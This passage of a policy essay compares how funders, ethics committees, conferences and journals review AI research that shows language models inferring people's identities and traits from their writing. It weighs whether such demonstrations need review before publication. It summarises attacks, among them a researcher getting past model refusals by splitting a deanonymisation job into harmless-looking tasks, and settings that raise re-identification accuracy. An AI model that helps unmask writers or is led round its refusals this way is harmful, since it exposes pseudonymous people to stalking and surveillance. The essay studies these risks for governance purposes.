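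In a survey of researchers from 23 of the seed projects, 58% said the review had influenced their design. Interviews with 16 researchers suggest a smaller effect. Four could name a specific change they had made, and one of their teams had rebuilt its main research question around privacy. Six said it was too early to tell. One other researcher said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected. The organizers had no measure of what researchers would have done without the review, and a few applicants had chosen this grant programme because of the review.

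One of the seed projects came close to attribute inference. Its team wanted to detect stress in people at work. The team acknowledged that oppressive employers and governments might use the technology, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specifics, the team described how it would protect its own data. After another exchange, the team promised to explain the privacy features of its design in every paper, and the panel accepted. That promise may influence other engineers, but it would not stop an employer from building the sensor without those features.

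By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation (NSF). Deliberate misuse had come up in 61% of HAI's projects and erosion of privacy in 45%. Both shares were well above those of the first year, although the organizers may have changed how they classified risks. The letter also describes a team that planned to predict the toxicity of new chemicals and realized, while filling in the statement, that its tool could help someone design poisons. The team consulted officials and other scientists, found existing guidance inadequate and went back to the ESR, which developed a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine.

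The Stanford Daily reported that the panel had also taken requests from researchers outside the grant process and had begun expanding beyond HAI. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for about 25 projects of up to $75,000 each, still requires the statement as the third page of the proposal and lists the panel's recommendation as one of seven selection criteria.

The ESR has little leverage over researchers who don't need a grant, and demonstrating a capability can be very cheap. Lermen and colleagues spent less than $2,000 on the experiments in which a model with web search identified people by name, an amount a professor could pay without asking a funder.

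Most American funders do not ask about harm in this way. NSF judges proposals partly on their "broader impacts", but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders word such criteria around public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention anything else. Stanford's letter urged NSF to ask about possible harms as well. The letter was a response to NSF's request for ideas on how to include ethical and social risks in its reviews. A section of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had prompted that request.

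### The European Union's ethics appraisal

The EU reviews the ethics of every proposal it is considering for funding under Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027. Applicants first complete a table of yes-or-no questions and explain how they will deal with each "yes". In the *Ethics Issues table* for 2026, applicants developing or using AI must say whether the work could raise concerns about human rights and values.

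Two ethics experts then screen the shortlisted proposals, according to the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022). If they find serious or complex issues, at least four outside experts carry out a fuller assessment. *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026), a Commission presentation for applicants, gives profiling and web-crawling as examples of such issues. A European version of the forum study would involve both, so it would probably get the fuller assessment.

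The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) requires applicants to consider whether their methods or knowledge could serve unethical purposes they did not intend. Its examples include surveillance technology and profiling methods that someone could use to stigmatize, harass or intimidate people. Security screeners deal separately with results that could help terrorists or other criminals.

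If misuse is possible, applicants must assess the risk and explain how they will prevent it. The Commission suggests using dummy data, appointing an independent ethics adviser or publishing only part of the results. For the Pittsburgh study, this could mean using invented profiles and leaving the prompt out of the paper.

The experts can clear a proposal, clear it on conditions or ask for more information. They can declare it ethically unacceptable only after a second assessment, which the Commission reserves for cases where nobody can write suitable conditions. They can also order checks during the project.

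*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) covers two large schemes in the EU's previous research programme and reports that ethics reviewers very rarely reject proposals. Of 8,482 proposals selected for funding between 2016 and 2019, 58% received only conditional clearance. In those proposals, applicants had listed about 8,000 ethics issues and the experts found about 18,300. Most of the issues concerned human participants, personal data, environmental safety and work in non-EU countries.

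These figures show that experts see problems applicants miss, but not whether the conditions changed the research. For individual fellowships, more than 99% of the conditions were due after the applicant had signed the grant agreement. For grants from the European Research Council, which funds both newer and established scientists, the share was 26%. A funder can still withhold later payments after the agreement is signed, but by then the project has money and staff.

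In May 2026 the Commission's research ethics team added advice on fundamental rights, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026). It gives researchers a method for working out which rights their AI system may affect, and reviewers a matching questionnaire. The advice is not binding, and Mantelero warns applicants that experts may reach different conclusions about very similar projects.

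Researchers using the method rate the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach, how severe it would be and how hard it would be to repair (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). Researchers are not allowed to turn the ratings into numbers or average them.

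In the forum study, for instance, a team might rate the danger to private life as very high, the danger of discrimination as high, and the danger to free expression as medium, because some people would stop writing about their health. Averaging the ratings would make the danger to private life look less serious. Mantelero's method requires the team to address that danger separately.

Mantelero recommends an additional rights assessment because the data protection assessment required by the GDPR covers all rights in principle but rarely does in practice. Organizations describe every problem in terms of data protection. A team could show that it stores the comments securely and keeps them no longer than necessary, and never discuss what an employer might do with the method. Reviewers who follow this advice will ask for a rights assessment if a proposal lacks one.

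### Committees in Germany and China

German universities approach the subject through security. In 2014 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, recommended that research institutions set up committees on the ethics of security-relevant research. They updated the recommendations in 2022. Much of the original concern was about dangerous viruses, but the definition of security-relevant research also covers other work whose results someone could misuse to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. One of the examples is speech recognition research, which could help someone spy on communications.

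The committees concentrate on research that someone could directly misuse to do considerable damage. A prompt that anyone can paste into a chatbot can be misused directly. The committee would have to judge whether exposing a forum user's illness is considerable damage, and its answer might depend on whether one user or a million could be exposed.

A German committee usually learns of a project from the researcher. The DFG also expects applicants to consider misuse and to attach a committee's opinion if the risk is considerable. The committee can advise the researcher to change the design, limit publication or, in an extreme case, give up the project. It normally cannot forbid the work, because the German constitution protects freedom of research. This system depends on researchers recognizing dangers in their own work, and judging by the EU figures, they often fail to do so.

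China has made ethics review a legal duty for companies as well as universities. Ten bodies led by the Ministry of Science and Technology issued trial measures that took effect in December 2023. Institutions working in sensitive fields, including AI, must set up an ethics committee of at least seven people, including some from outside the institution. The measures apply to research that uses personal information, and to work without human subjects if it may pose ethical risks to health, the environment or public order. Taking the data from a public forum would therefore not exempt the Pittsburgh study from the measures.

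A project cannot start until the Chinese committee approves it. For AI projects, members check how the researchers will handle data and whether the algorithm is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. Some activities also need a second review by outside experts, including work on algorithms able to mobilize public opinion or guide "social consciousness" and on highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake. A persuasion experiment like the one on r/ChangeMyView might need the second review, while software that only infers illnesses seems not to. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft rules on AI ethics.

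On paper, the Chinese rules avoid two gaps in the American system, since they cover privately funded companies and allow a committee to consider harm to society. But a committee that must protect public order may find it hard to approve a study showing how the police could profile citizens.

### Conferences

Conferences review finished papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, introduced a compulsory section on "broader impact" in 2020. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) describes the process, in which technical reviewers flag problematic papers for review by a group of ethics experts.

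The conference rejects few papers on ethical grounds. The programme chairs reported that 13 of more than 9,000 submissions received an ethics review in 2020, and that they rejected four of these on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions. In 2021 technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) report in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* that the conference accepted several papers on conditions that year and rejected one for ethical reasons.

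NeurIPS has since replaced the free-form statement with a detailed checklist, as *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023) describes. Authors now state whether they discuss negative effects on society and whether they have put safeguards on any data or model that people could easily misuse. They may answer "no" if they give a reason. Papers on basic research need not speculate about distant uses, but they should point out any direct path to a harmful one. The forum study's method is itself such a path, so the paper would need to mention it.

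The statements tend to be optimistic. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) suggests that authors may choose their tone with reviewers in mind, and that people doing theoretical work often struggle to foresee remote consequences. Researchers who demonstrate a capability have a different incentive. The danger is their result, so they benefit from describing the threat as serious and their own contribution to it as small.

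Nishi and colleagues also looked at what happens after a paper is flagged at ICLR, another large AI conference, where reviewers tick a box to request an ethics review. Flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the 2,498 papers flagged over those years, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected, though reviewers usually had technical objections too. The researchers searched for later versions of these papers and found 446. They then compared the methods and procedures that had worried the reviewer with those in the new version.

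| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In some of the 76 papers with real changes, the authors had removed identifying details, obtained consent or restricted access to data. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped the concessions after the paper was rejected. In most of those cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so reviewers at the next conference might easily miss it.

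Some of the 83% who changed no methods or procedures had no good objection to act on. A reviewer can flag a paper by mistake, and in six of the 25 cases the researchers examined, the practice in question was already in place. The search also found no later version of about three-quarters of the papers. Some authors may have given up a project because of the flag, which would be the strongest effect it could have. Even so, this is a poor result for a process meant to change research. Timing explains much of it, because authors have already collected their data and run their experiments by the time a reviewer objects.

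Since its 2025 meeting, USENIX Security, a leading conference on computer security, has required every submission to include a section on ethics. In it, authors identify the stakeholders, meaning everyone the research may affect, and consider the possible harms and benefits to each. They also describe what they did to reduce the harms, and justify both doing the research and publishing it. The conference can reject a paper on ethical grounds even if an ethics board approved the study.

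In the ethics section of their re-identification study, Lermen and colleagues identify the primary stakeholders as people who write under pseudonyms, the users whose data they analysed, and vulnerable people who depend on anonymity, such as activists, abuse survivors and whistleblowers. They list platforms, other researchers, possible attackers and society at large as secondary stakeholders. The harms they foresee include stalking, government surveillance and people becoming afraid to speak. They conclude that publishing is worth the "marginal risks" because the capability already exists in models that anyone can use.

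That is a far wider range of people than an American IRB would consider, and considering them led the authors to explain a decision that many papers do not discuss. But the authors both chose the stakeholders and spoke for them. Their list includes Reddit and Hacker News users but omits the interviewed scientists, who were the only genuinely anonymous people they tried to identify. The scientists appear later, in a sentence about mitigation. The authors do not report asking any whistleblower or abuse survivor whether the warning was worth the risk. They also do not estimate how much easier their paper makes an attack, although their conclusion depends on that.

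### Journals and harm to groups

In 2022 Nature Portfolio, which publishes *Nature* and its sister journals, issued guidance on harm to groups of people who did not take part in a study. An editorial that August in one of the journals, *Nature Human Behaviour*, said that editors applying the guidance may ask authors to change a paper, refuse to publish it, or correct or retract it later. Grounds include content that assumes one human group is inferior to another, and content that undermines a group's rights and dignity or that people "could reasonably" perceive as doing so.

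Critics saw a threat to academic freedom. The psychologist Steven Pinker accused *Nature Human Behaviour* of enforcing a political creed and said he would no longer review for it, publish in it or cite it. Critics object that the test is vague, since almost any finding about a group can offend someone who could claim to be reasonable. They also argue that if editors reject accurate but unwelcome findings, readers can no longer treat the published record as a fair sample of the evidence, and even the published findings become harder to trust.

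The editors had addressed the conflict in the editorial itself, writing, "Although academic freedom is fundamental, it is not unbounded." They argued that the harm to a group may sometimes outweigh the value of publishing, just as the harm to a participant may outweigh the value of an experiment. They promised to use the guidance cautiously and to consult ethics experts and advocacy groups where necessary.

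The comparison with participants is limited because an ethics board can ask for a safer experiment that answers the same question, but an editor who rejects a finding can't suggest a safer one. Editors have a stronger case when they ask for changes to a paper. For example, an editor using this guidance could have asked Wang and Kosinski to drop their claim about hormones and keep their warning about privacy. Their journal checked only that the IRB had approved the study.

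The guidance is better suited to claims about groups than to tools. A paper on guessing illnesses from forum comments may contain nothing derogatory about people with diabetes and still help an insurer find them. An editor worried about that would have to examine the paper's prompt rather than how it describes patients.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | When it happens | What it covers | What it can do |
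|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's ESR | Before HAI releases a grant | Projects HAI wants to fund | Require answers; recommend against a grant, with HAI deciding |
| Horizon Europe appraisal | Before the EU signs a grant, with possible later checks | Shortlisted proposals | Set conditions; reject after a second assessment |
| German committees | Usually before the work, when a researcher asks | Research that others could seriously misuse | Advise |
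| Chinese ethics committees | Before the work | Research by universities, institutes and companies that uses personal data or may harm society | Refuse approval |
| NeurIPS ethics review | After submission | Papers that reviewers flag | Advise the chairs, who can reject or set conditions |
| USENIX Security | At submission | Every paper | Reject |
| Nature Portfolio guidance | At submission and after publication | Papers that may harm human groups | Require changes, refuse, correct or retract |

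Conferences and journals can influence only a paper's text and what its authors release with it. This influence still matters when a paper demonstrates a capability, because much of the danger comes from the published method.

### How studies get past these reviews

The paper is often already public when a conference reviews it, because AI researchers commonly post a preprint when they submit or earlier. Lermen and colleagues and Li both posted their re-identification studies this way. If a conference then asked researchers to remove a prompt, anyone could still find it in the older version. Rejection does not help either, because the preprint stays online and the authors can submit the paper elsewhere.

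Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. They also suggest that conferences review the ethics of a project before its authors collect data, as a condition for submitting the full paper later. Both measures would make it harder to get past an ethics objection by submitting the paper again, but neither would affect someone who publishes only a preprint.

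Companies outside China can avoid most of these checks by funding their own research and publishing it on their own websites. Many keep their internal ethics committees' decisions private to protect trade secrets, and the Ada Lovelace Institute found that they also require outside experts to sign strict non-disclosure agreements. Company researchers who want the prestige of a NeurIPS paper still go through its review, so the checks are weakest for work that a company doesn't want examined.

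Reviewers also depend heavily on what the authors tell them. Stanford's panel and the EU's experts both found many risks that applicants had left out, so outside review helps. But they worked from proposals, so they could notice that a team had not considered stalkers but could not see that it had kept a file of real names. Conference reviewers likewise see the precautions that authors describe but can seldom check them. None of these bodies routinely consults the people whom the study might expose, though Nature's editors may choose to consult advocacy groups.

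Few decisions become public. Nishi and colleagues could trace the effect of ethics flags only because ICLR publishes the reviews of every submission, including rejected ones. NeurIPS and ICML release rejected papers only if the authors agree. Stanford's organizers published totals and three cases without identifying the projects, and the EU study used anonymized records that did not show what any proposal was about. Outside ICLR, researchers planning a capability demonstration can seldom find out how reviewers treated a similar one, and reviewers handling their first such paper have almost no precedents to consult.

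## Whether demonstrations need a separate review before publication

An ethics board reviews a capability demonstration before anyone knows the results, and a conference usually reviews it after the authors have posted a preprint. Pre-publication review would come between the two. A body other than the ethics board would read the finished work before the authors released any of it, and decide whether it should be published and in how much detail.

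For the Pittsburgh study, such a body could clear the whole paper, ask the researcher to leave out the prompt, hold the paper for a month while the forum changes its settings, or let other scientists see the code only on request. As a last resort, it could advise against publishing. The ethics board would already have asked whether the study protects its thousand users, so this body would focus on how the paper could affect everyone else who writes on forums.

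### Choices in setting up the body

Someone has to decide which papers the body reviews. If authors refer their own work, the body will miss papers whose authors see no danger, as the German committees may. It will always have a backlog if it reviews every AI paper. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a set of recommendations from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, universities and civil-society groups, suggests sorting AI research into risk levels, as laboratories do with germs. Higher levels would cover techniques that make an activity vastly more scalable, work involving protected characteristics, and applications that could infringe people's rights. The Pittsburgh study would meet all three criteria.

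Reviewers would need to know how much a paper adds to what people can already do, and who would use it against whom. Engineers at AI companies can judge how much of a technique is new, but they may not want a paper that embarrasses their product to be published. People who work with stalking victims know how abusers search, but may not be able to tell a new technique from an old one.

Without a deadline, the review body could block a paper by doing nothing. One remedy is to let authors publish after, say, 30 days unless the body has objected and given its reasons.

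A review body can bind authors only if a law backs it or it controls something they want, such as a grant, a job or a place in a journal. Otherwise it is advisory and depends on their goodwill. In the United States, a law that forced private researchers to submit their papers to a panel would probably face a free speech challenge under the First Amendment.

Authors would want to appeal a refusal, and people endangered by the paper might also want to appeal an approval. Those people would first have to be told what the paper contains, which would partly publish it.

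### What researchers have proposed

The best-known proposals for AI research each contain part of this design. In *It's Time to Do Something* (2021, first posted in 2018), Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues asked existing peer reviewers in computer science, rather than a new body, to insist that authors discuss harms as rigorously as benefits. They would still publish a paper that seemed likely to do more harm than good even after possible remedies, but universities would count the choice of harmful projects against its author in hiring and promotion, as they do plagiarism. They were stricter about grants, since nobody is entitled to public money for research that hurts the public.

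Partnership on AI came closer to pre-publication review. It recommended that journals and conferences set up a separate process for papers that are good enough to accept but pose a significant risk. Experts from several fields would look for a way to publish the work in some form, for example by cutting passages, releasing it in stages or giving the code only to vetted people. It thought this could be particularly important for papers that demonstrate AI methods for attacks, because their authors need to warn others without giving attackers the means. It also told reviewers not to rely on the harms that authors list, since authors would soon learn to list fewer.

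Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, would give institutions a binding veto, mainly to stop military use of AI research. Preset conditions would trigger it, including surveillance that targets marginalized groups. Representatives of the surveilled communities would have as much power as the technical experts, and authors could appeal. The veto would cover the transfer and deployment of research but expressly exclude publication. That distinction makes sense for a contract with a weapons company, but not for the Pittsburgh study, where publishing the prompt transfers the whole tool.

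| | Hecht and colleagues | Partnership on AI | Sahoo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Ordinary peer reviewers | A separate panel from several fields | Veto committees that include affected communities |
| Which work | All papers and grant proposals | Acceptable papers that pose a significant risk | Work that meets preset danger thresholds |
| Power over a paper | Can require a discussion of harms | Can seek cuts or delay, or withhold it | None, since the veto covers transfer and deployment |

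Other proposals would help researchers earlier. After holding two public meetings with Partnership on AI in May 2020, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute recommended tools for making publication decisions and a network of peers. In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, Brenneis (2025) argues for measures early in the research process, because AI is hard to govern later.

### The case for a separate body

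The argument for a separate body runs as follows:

1. Publishing a demonstration adds to what abusers can do.
2. Its authors misjudge how much it adds.
3. No existing body has the job of judging this for them.
4. Nobody can take back a method once it is out.
5. Someone else should therefore judge it before release.

Whether publication helps abusers depends on what a paper contains beyond the finding that a model can guess who someone is. Researchers also report what makes the method work better. When Lermen and colleagues linked Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, a search step alone found 4.4% of the matches at 99% precision. Adding a step in which a model reasoned about the leading candidates raised this to 45.1%. When Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 the public list of ICML reviewers with each anonymous review, its accuracy on 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. On Reddit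 accounts that the model had little knowledge of, the highest reasoning-effort setting raised its accuracy from 8% to 44%, though there were only 19 such accounts.

These results would help someone trying to unmask a critic, but they would also help defenders. For example, a conference that reads about the reviewer list may stop publishing one. A review body would have to decide whether defenders could act on each detail. It might approve publishing the result about the list but ask for less detail on the settings.

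Withholding parts of a paper may also protect less than it used to. *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models drafted plans for misusing 51 published papers on language processing. The researchers did not test whether the plans would work. If some would, a determined reader with a good model could fill in the missing parts.

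The evidence that authors misjudge their work comes mostly from neighbouring fields. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) covers 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Authors acknowledged possible misuse in 57% of the papers but reported countermeasures in only 15%. Some may have done more than they reported, since 43% of the papers came without code and a few authors may have withheld it for safety. Similarly, Stanford's review panel found risks that most applicants had missed.

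Researchers who publish privacy demonstrations seem more careful, and all four language-model teams withheld something, but their reasons for publishing are harder to check. Li called the added risk limited because the tools are easy to get and the attack needs no special skill, so motivated attackers could discover it and might already be using it. Neither Li nor Lermen and colleagues estimated how many more people would try the attack after reading about it, and all of them had an interest in the answer. *When Intent Isn't Enough* (Williams-Jones, 2026) argues that asking what researchers meant to do misses the harms that arise when others reuse their work.

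USENIX Security and the German committees already do some of the review before publication, but the conference has no say over preprints, and the committees normally depend on the author to approach them.

The claim that release is permanent has the best support. The Zurich researchers who ran the Reddit persuasion experiment decided not to publish, yet anyone can still read their draft. A review body that wrongly withholds a prompt can release it a year later, but it cannot take back one it wrongly cleared. Delay can also cause permanent harm, because a person who would have deleted an old account after reading the paper may be identified while the committee deliberates.

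### The objection that the ability is already public

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words from an unpublished political column into Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written them, and the model named her. Piper writes in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that it also recognized her in kinds of writing she had never published. These included a school progress report, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier, according to Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI*. ChatGPT and Gemini mostly guessed other writers. SFist (2026) reported that a friend repeated the test on another computer and got the same answer, which makes it unlikely that the model was using information from Piper's account.

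In *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026), Jeff Kaufman went further than he had three years earlier, with less effort. To show then that he could unmask people on a discussion forum, he had to write his own code and run it on the exported posts of a small group. This time he told three public models, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, that he had a fun puzzle for them. Each named him as the writer of two unpublished blog paragraphs and part of an email about the fans at a dance. None recognized his college application drafts from 2003.

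The columnist Megan McArdle also tried this, and Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished novel to identify her, according to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026). In *Claude knows who you are* (2026), the blogger Stevens, who claims to be one of the most minor personalities on the internet, found that Claude denied any knowledge of the name but reliably recognized the writing.

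In these demonstrations, people tested their own writing, and Techdirt called the results "anecdata". Piper's friends who had written little online were harder to identify. For one private message, the model named two of the writer's close friends, who had published more. But Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in large tests in December.

If anyone can type the question into a chatbot, a review body that cuts the question from a paper protects nobody. The strength of this objection depends on how soon other people would have found the method anyway. In rough terms,

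added harm = (a − b) × h × T

Publishing a method harms about (a − b) × h × T more people, where a is the number of people a year who would misuse the method if the paper appeared, b is the number who would misuse it without the paper, h is how many people each of them would harm, and T is the number of years until the method becomes common knowledge without the paper. Suppose a paper raises the number of people who misuse the method from 50 a year to 80, each harms 10 people, and the method would become common knowledge in two years. Publication then harms (80 − 50) × 10 × 2 = 600 more people. If the method is only to ask a public chatbot a plain question, a and b are nearly equal and T is close to zero, so publication adds little harm.

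The same reasoning gives a different answer for older studies. In 2013 a stranger could not ask a public program what someone's Facebook Likes revealed. The researchers had matched the Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers with what the volunteers said about themselves. The 2017 study used standard software but needed a large set of labelled photographs, and few people would have known that the combination worked. T was several years in both cases, so a review body would have had a real decision to make.

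A separate review would still be useful when a result depends on something the public lacks, such as an unreleased model, private data or an unusual technique. A paper could be sent to review if a competent stranger couldn't already get the same result with public tools.

### Warnings, censorship and people who never ask

Defenders of open publication also argue that secrecy leaves the people targeted without a warning. A review body can answer that it would allow the warning and withhold only the method, but a warning without details is harder to believe and to act on. The argument for warning people also depends on their being able to protect themselves once they know. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, most attempts to hide a known trait failed. Piper had a more modest aim. She did not expect her readers to escape identification, but she did not want them "to be surprised".

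A committee might also delay or suppress unwelcome findings. GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign would have been natural members of a panel in 2017, but they had denounced the face study, whose basic finding held up when others repeated the work. A company with a seat might try to stop a paper like Li's, which exposed a weakness in Anthropic's dataset. To reduce this danger, the committee could be allowed to question details but not conclusions, required to publish its reasons, and given a deadline after which it has no say. But no procedure removes the problem Partnership on AI warned about, that people weigh the same risks differently.

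The hardest objection to a separate review is that it would not cover companies and individuals. Piper's demonstration appeared in a social media post and a magazine article, and no university, funder or conference had any say in it. A publication review protects nobody if someone else posts the same method a week later. Defenders of review could reply that ethics boards also miss private researchers and are still worth having, but those boards protect the people in the studies they review. The risk of someone else posting the method is another reason to reserve review for results that few people could produce.

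### Mutated bird flu and software flaws

Biologists have tried something close to pre-publication review. In 2011 two teams funded by the US government, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government consulted its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, created after the anthrax attacks of 2001. In December the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but not the details that would let others repeat the work.

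The advice soon ran into problems. Fouchier had already described the main result at a conference, and there was no system for passing the missing details to scientists who needed them to watch for dangerous strains. In January 2012 flu researchers paused such experiments for about a year, and in February a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its advice, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

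Partnership on AI points out that nobody knows whether the journals would have followed the original advice, because it was reversed. The Dutch government had stronger powers. It made Fouchier apply for an export licence before sending the revised paper abroad, and granted the licence in April.

Researchers who find software flaws rely on a deadline instead of a committee. They tell the program's maker privately and agree on a date for going public, which gives the maker time to fix the flaw and a reason to do it promptly. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, gives makers 90 days and then publishes even if the flaw isn't fixed. If the maker fixes it in time, the team normally waits 30 days after the fix so that users can install it.

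| | H5N1 papers | Software flaw | Traits or names inferred from old posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use the method | A few well-equipped laboratories | People with some technical skill, until users update | Often anyone with a chatbot |
| Who decides on release | Authors and journals, with a government board's advice | The finder, after notice to the maker | The authors |
| What delay achieves | Time to revise the papers and argue about safety | Time to write and install a fix | Little, unless one organization controls the data |

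Review of the H5N1 papers could keep mutations and laboratory steps out of print that were hard to work out independently. Most language-model demonstrations contain no comparable details. Strangers can exploit them as easily as software flaws, but a 90-day deadline makes sense for software because its maker can fix the flaw, and these demonstrations have no maker who can do that.

### Looking for a patch

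A software patch protects users who install it from the flaw it fixes. When the exposed data are people's old posts, several parties can help, but none can protect people as fully as a patch does.

The forum can limit bulk downloads, which would slow a stranger trying to profile thousands of users, but it cannot control copies already in archives. Training the model to refuse would not be enough either, since Li got past refusals by splitting the job into tasks that looked harmless.

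Deleting posts does not remove what a trained model has already learned about a user's writing. Having an AI rewrite new posts before publishing them gives users some protection, but it does not protect their old posts. When Desai and colleagues rewrote Reddit comments this way, the share that Opus 5.5 attributed correctly fell from 16.8% to 10.4%.

Li's case came closest to having someone who could fix the problem, because Anthropic controlled the official copy of the interviews. Taking them down would have protected the interviewees from anyone who had not yet downloaded the files, but Anthropic chose to leave them up. Waiting longer to publish would not have helped, and Li expects the danger to grow as more of the scientists' projects appear in print.

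A review body should therefore not copy the software deadline unchanged. Delaying a demonstration makes sense when a named organization has promised to do something by a certain date, such as withdrawing a dataset or closing a bulk download. Without such a promise, a delay leaves people exposed and uninformed for longer.

In a recent case outside privacy, companies decided what to disclose without a review body. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The companies made the decision themselves, after reporting the weaknesses to the US government and consulting it closely on what to disclose and when.

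This was a strong case for withholding, since the models were not public and a patch exists. Newer encryption standards rest on different mathematics, and both companies plan to finish moving their systems to them in the first half of 2027. But the patch protects only new messages. Someone who has stored old encrypted messages may be able to read them once the method is known, much as someone who has archived old forum posts can use a better model to infer more from them.

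The announcement also had the usual drawback of a partial warning. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. With an outside body, the public might have had someone other than the two companies and the government to ask whether the secrecy was justified. That body could also have set a date for reconsidering the secrecy, which the joint statement did not do.

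### What happened after earlier demonstrations

The best-known misuse connected with a demonstration followed the 2013 study of Facebook Likes. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the same university as the study's co-author David Stillwell, used a quiz app to collect data about quiz takers and their friends. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that wanted personality profiles of American voters. Facebook later estimated that this involved the data of up to 87 million people.

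The case supports both sides. The published study had shown that Likes could reveal personality, which the consultancy wanted to exploit. But Kogan worked close to the original researchers and might have known the method anyway, and the British data protection regulator later concluded that the company had mostly used well-known techniques. Facebook had already hidden Likes from the public, but this did not prevent the collection because it still let apps gather data about a user's friends.

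Models refuse about as rarely as they did three years ago. In 2023, most companies' models rarely refused when Staab and colleagues asked them to infer traits. In tests by Desai and colleagues in late 2026, the two Anthropic models refused to name a writer most often, but for under 2% of the texts. Fable 5.2 declined in writing or called the author anonymous 162 times, but mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person in only 50 of those answers. The two studies are hard to compare because their tasks differ, but they give no sign that three years of published warnings made models more cautious.

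AI companies can respond when they see a danger as serious. In the cryptography announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Anthropic's programming tool left far more of the Reddit requests unanswered than its developer interface did, so a stricter setting for questions about identity seems technically possible.

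The effects on websites and laws are harder to trace. Reddit began charging for large-scale access to its data in 2023, before the study by Staab and colleagues appeared, and its chief executive said the reason was that AI companies were profiting from the data. The EU has banned software that infers sexual orientation from biometric data, which is close to what the 2017 study did, but this does not show that the study led to the ban.

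It is well documented that people quickly repeat a simple demonstration once it is published. Piper posted her result on April 17, 2026, Stevens published instructions for repeating it the next day, and Kaufman's test followed on April 21. All three used their own writing, but a stalker could have followed the same steps just as fast. When the method was harder, other researchers did the follow-up, with Lermen and colleagues repeating Li's attempt on the interviewed scientists.

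There is equally little evidence that withholding works. OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 for fear of misuse, released larger versions in stages, and published the whole model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It is unclear whether the delay prevented misuse or whether little would have occurred anyway.

There seems to be no published count of people identified or profiled using a method from one of these papers. Victims seldom learn how a stalker found them, and an employer who rejects an applicant over an inferred illness has a strong reason to hide it. AI companies could learn more by counting the requests they received to identify a writer or guess a stranger's health in the weeks before and after a paper appeared. They could publish the totals without exposing any user, which would give reviewers their first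 real estimate of the difference between a and b.
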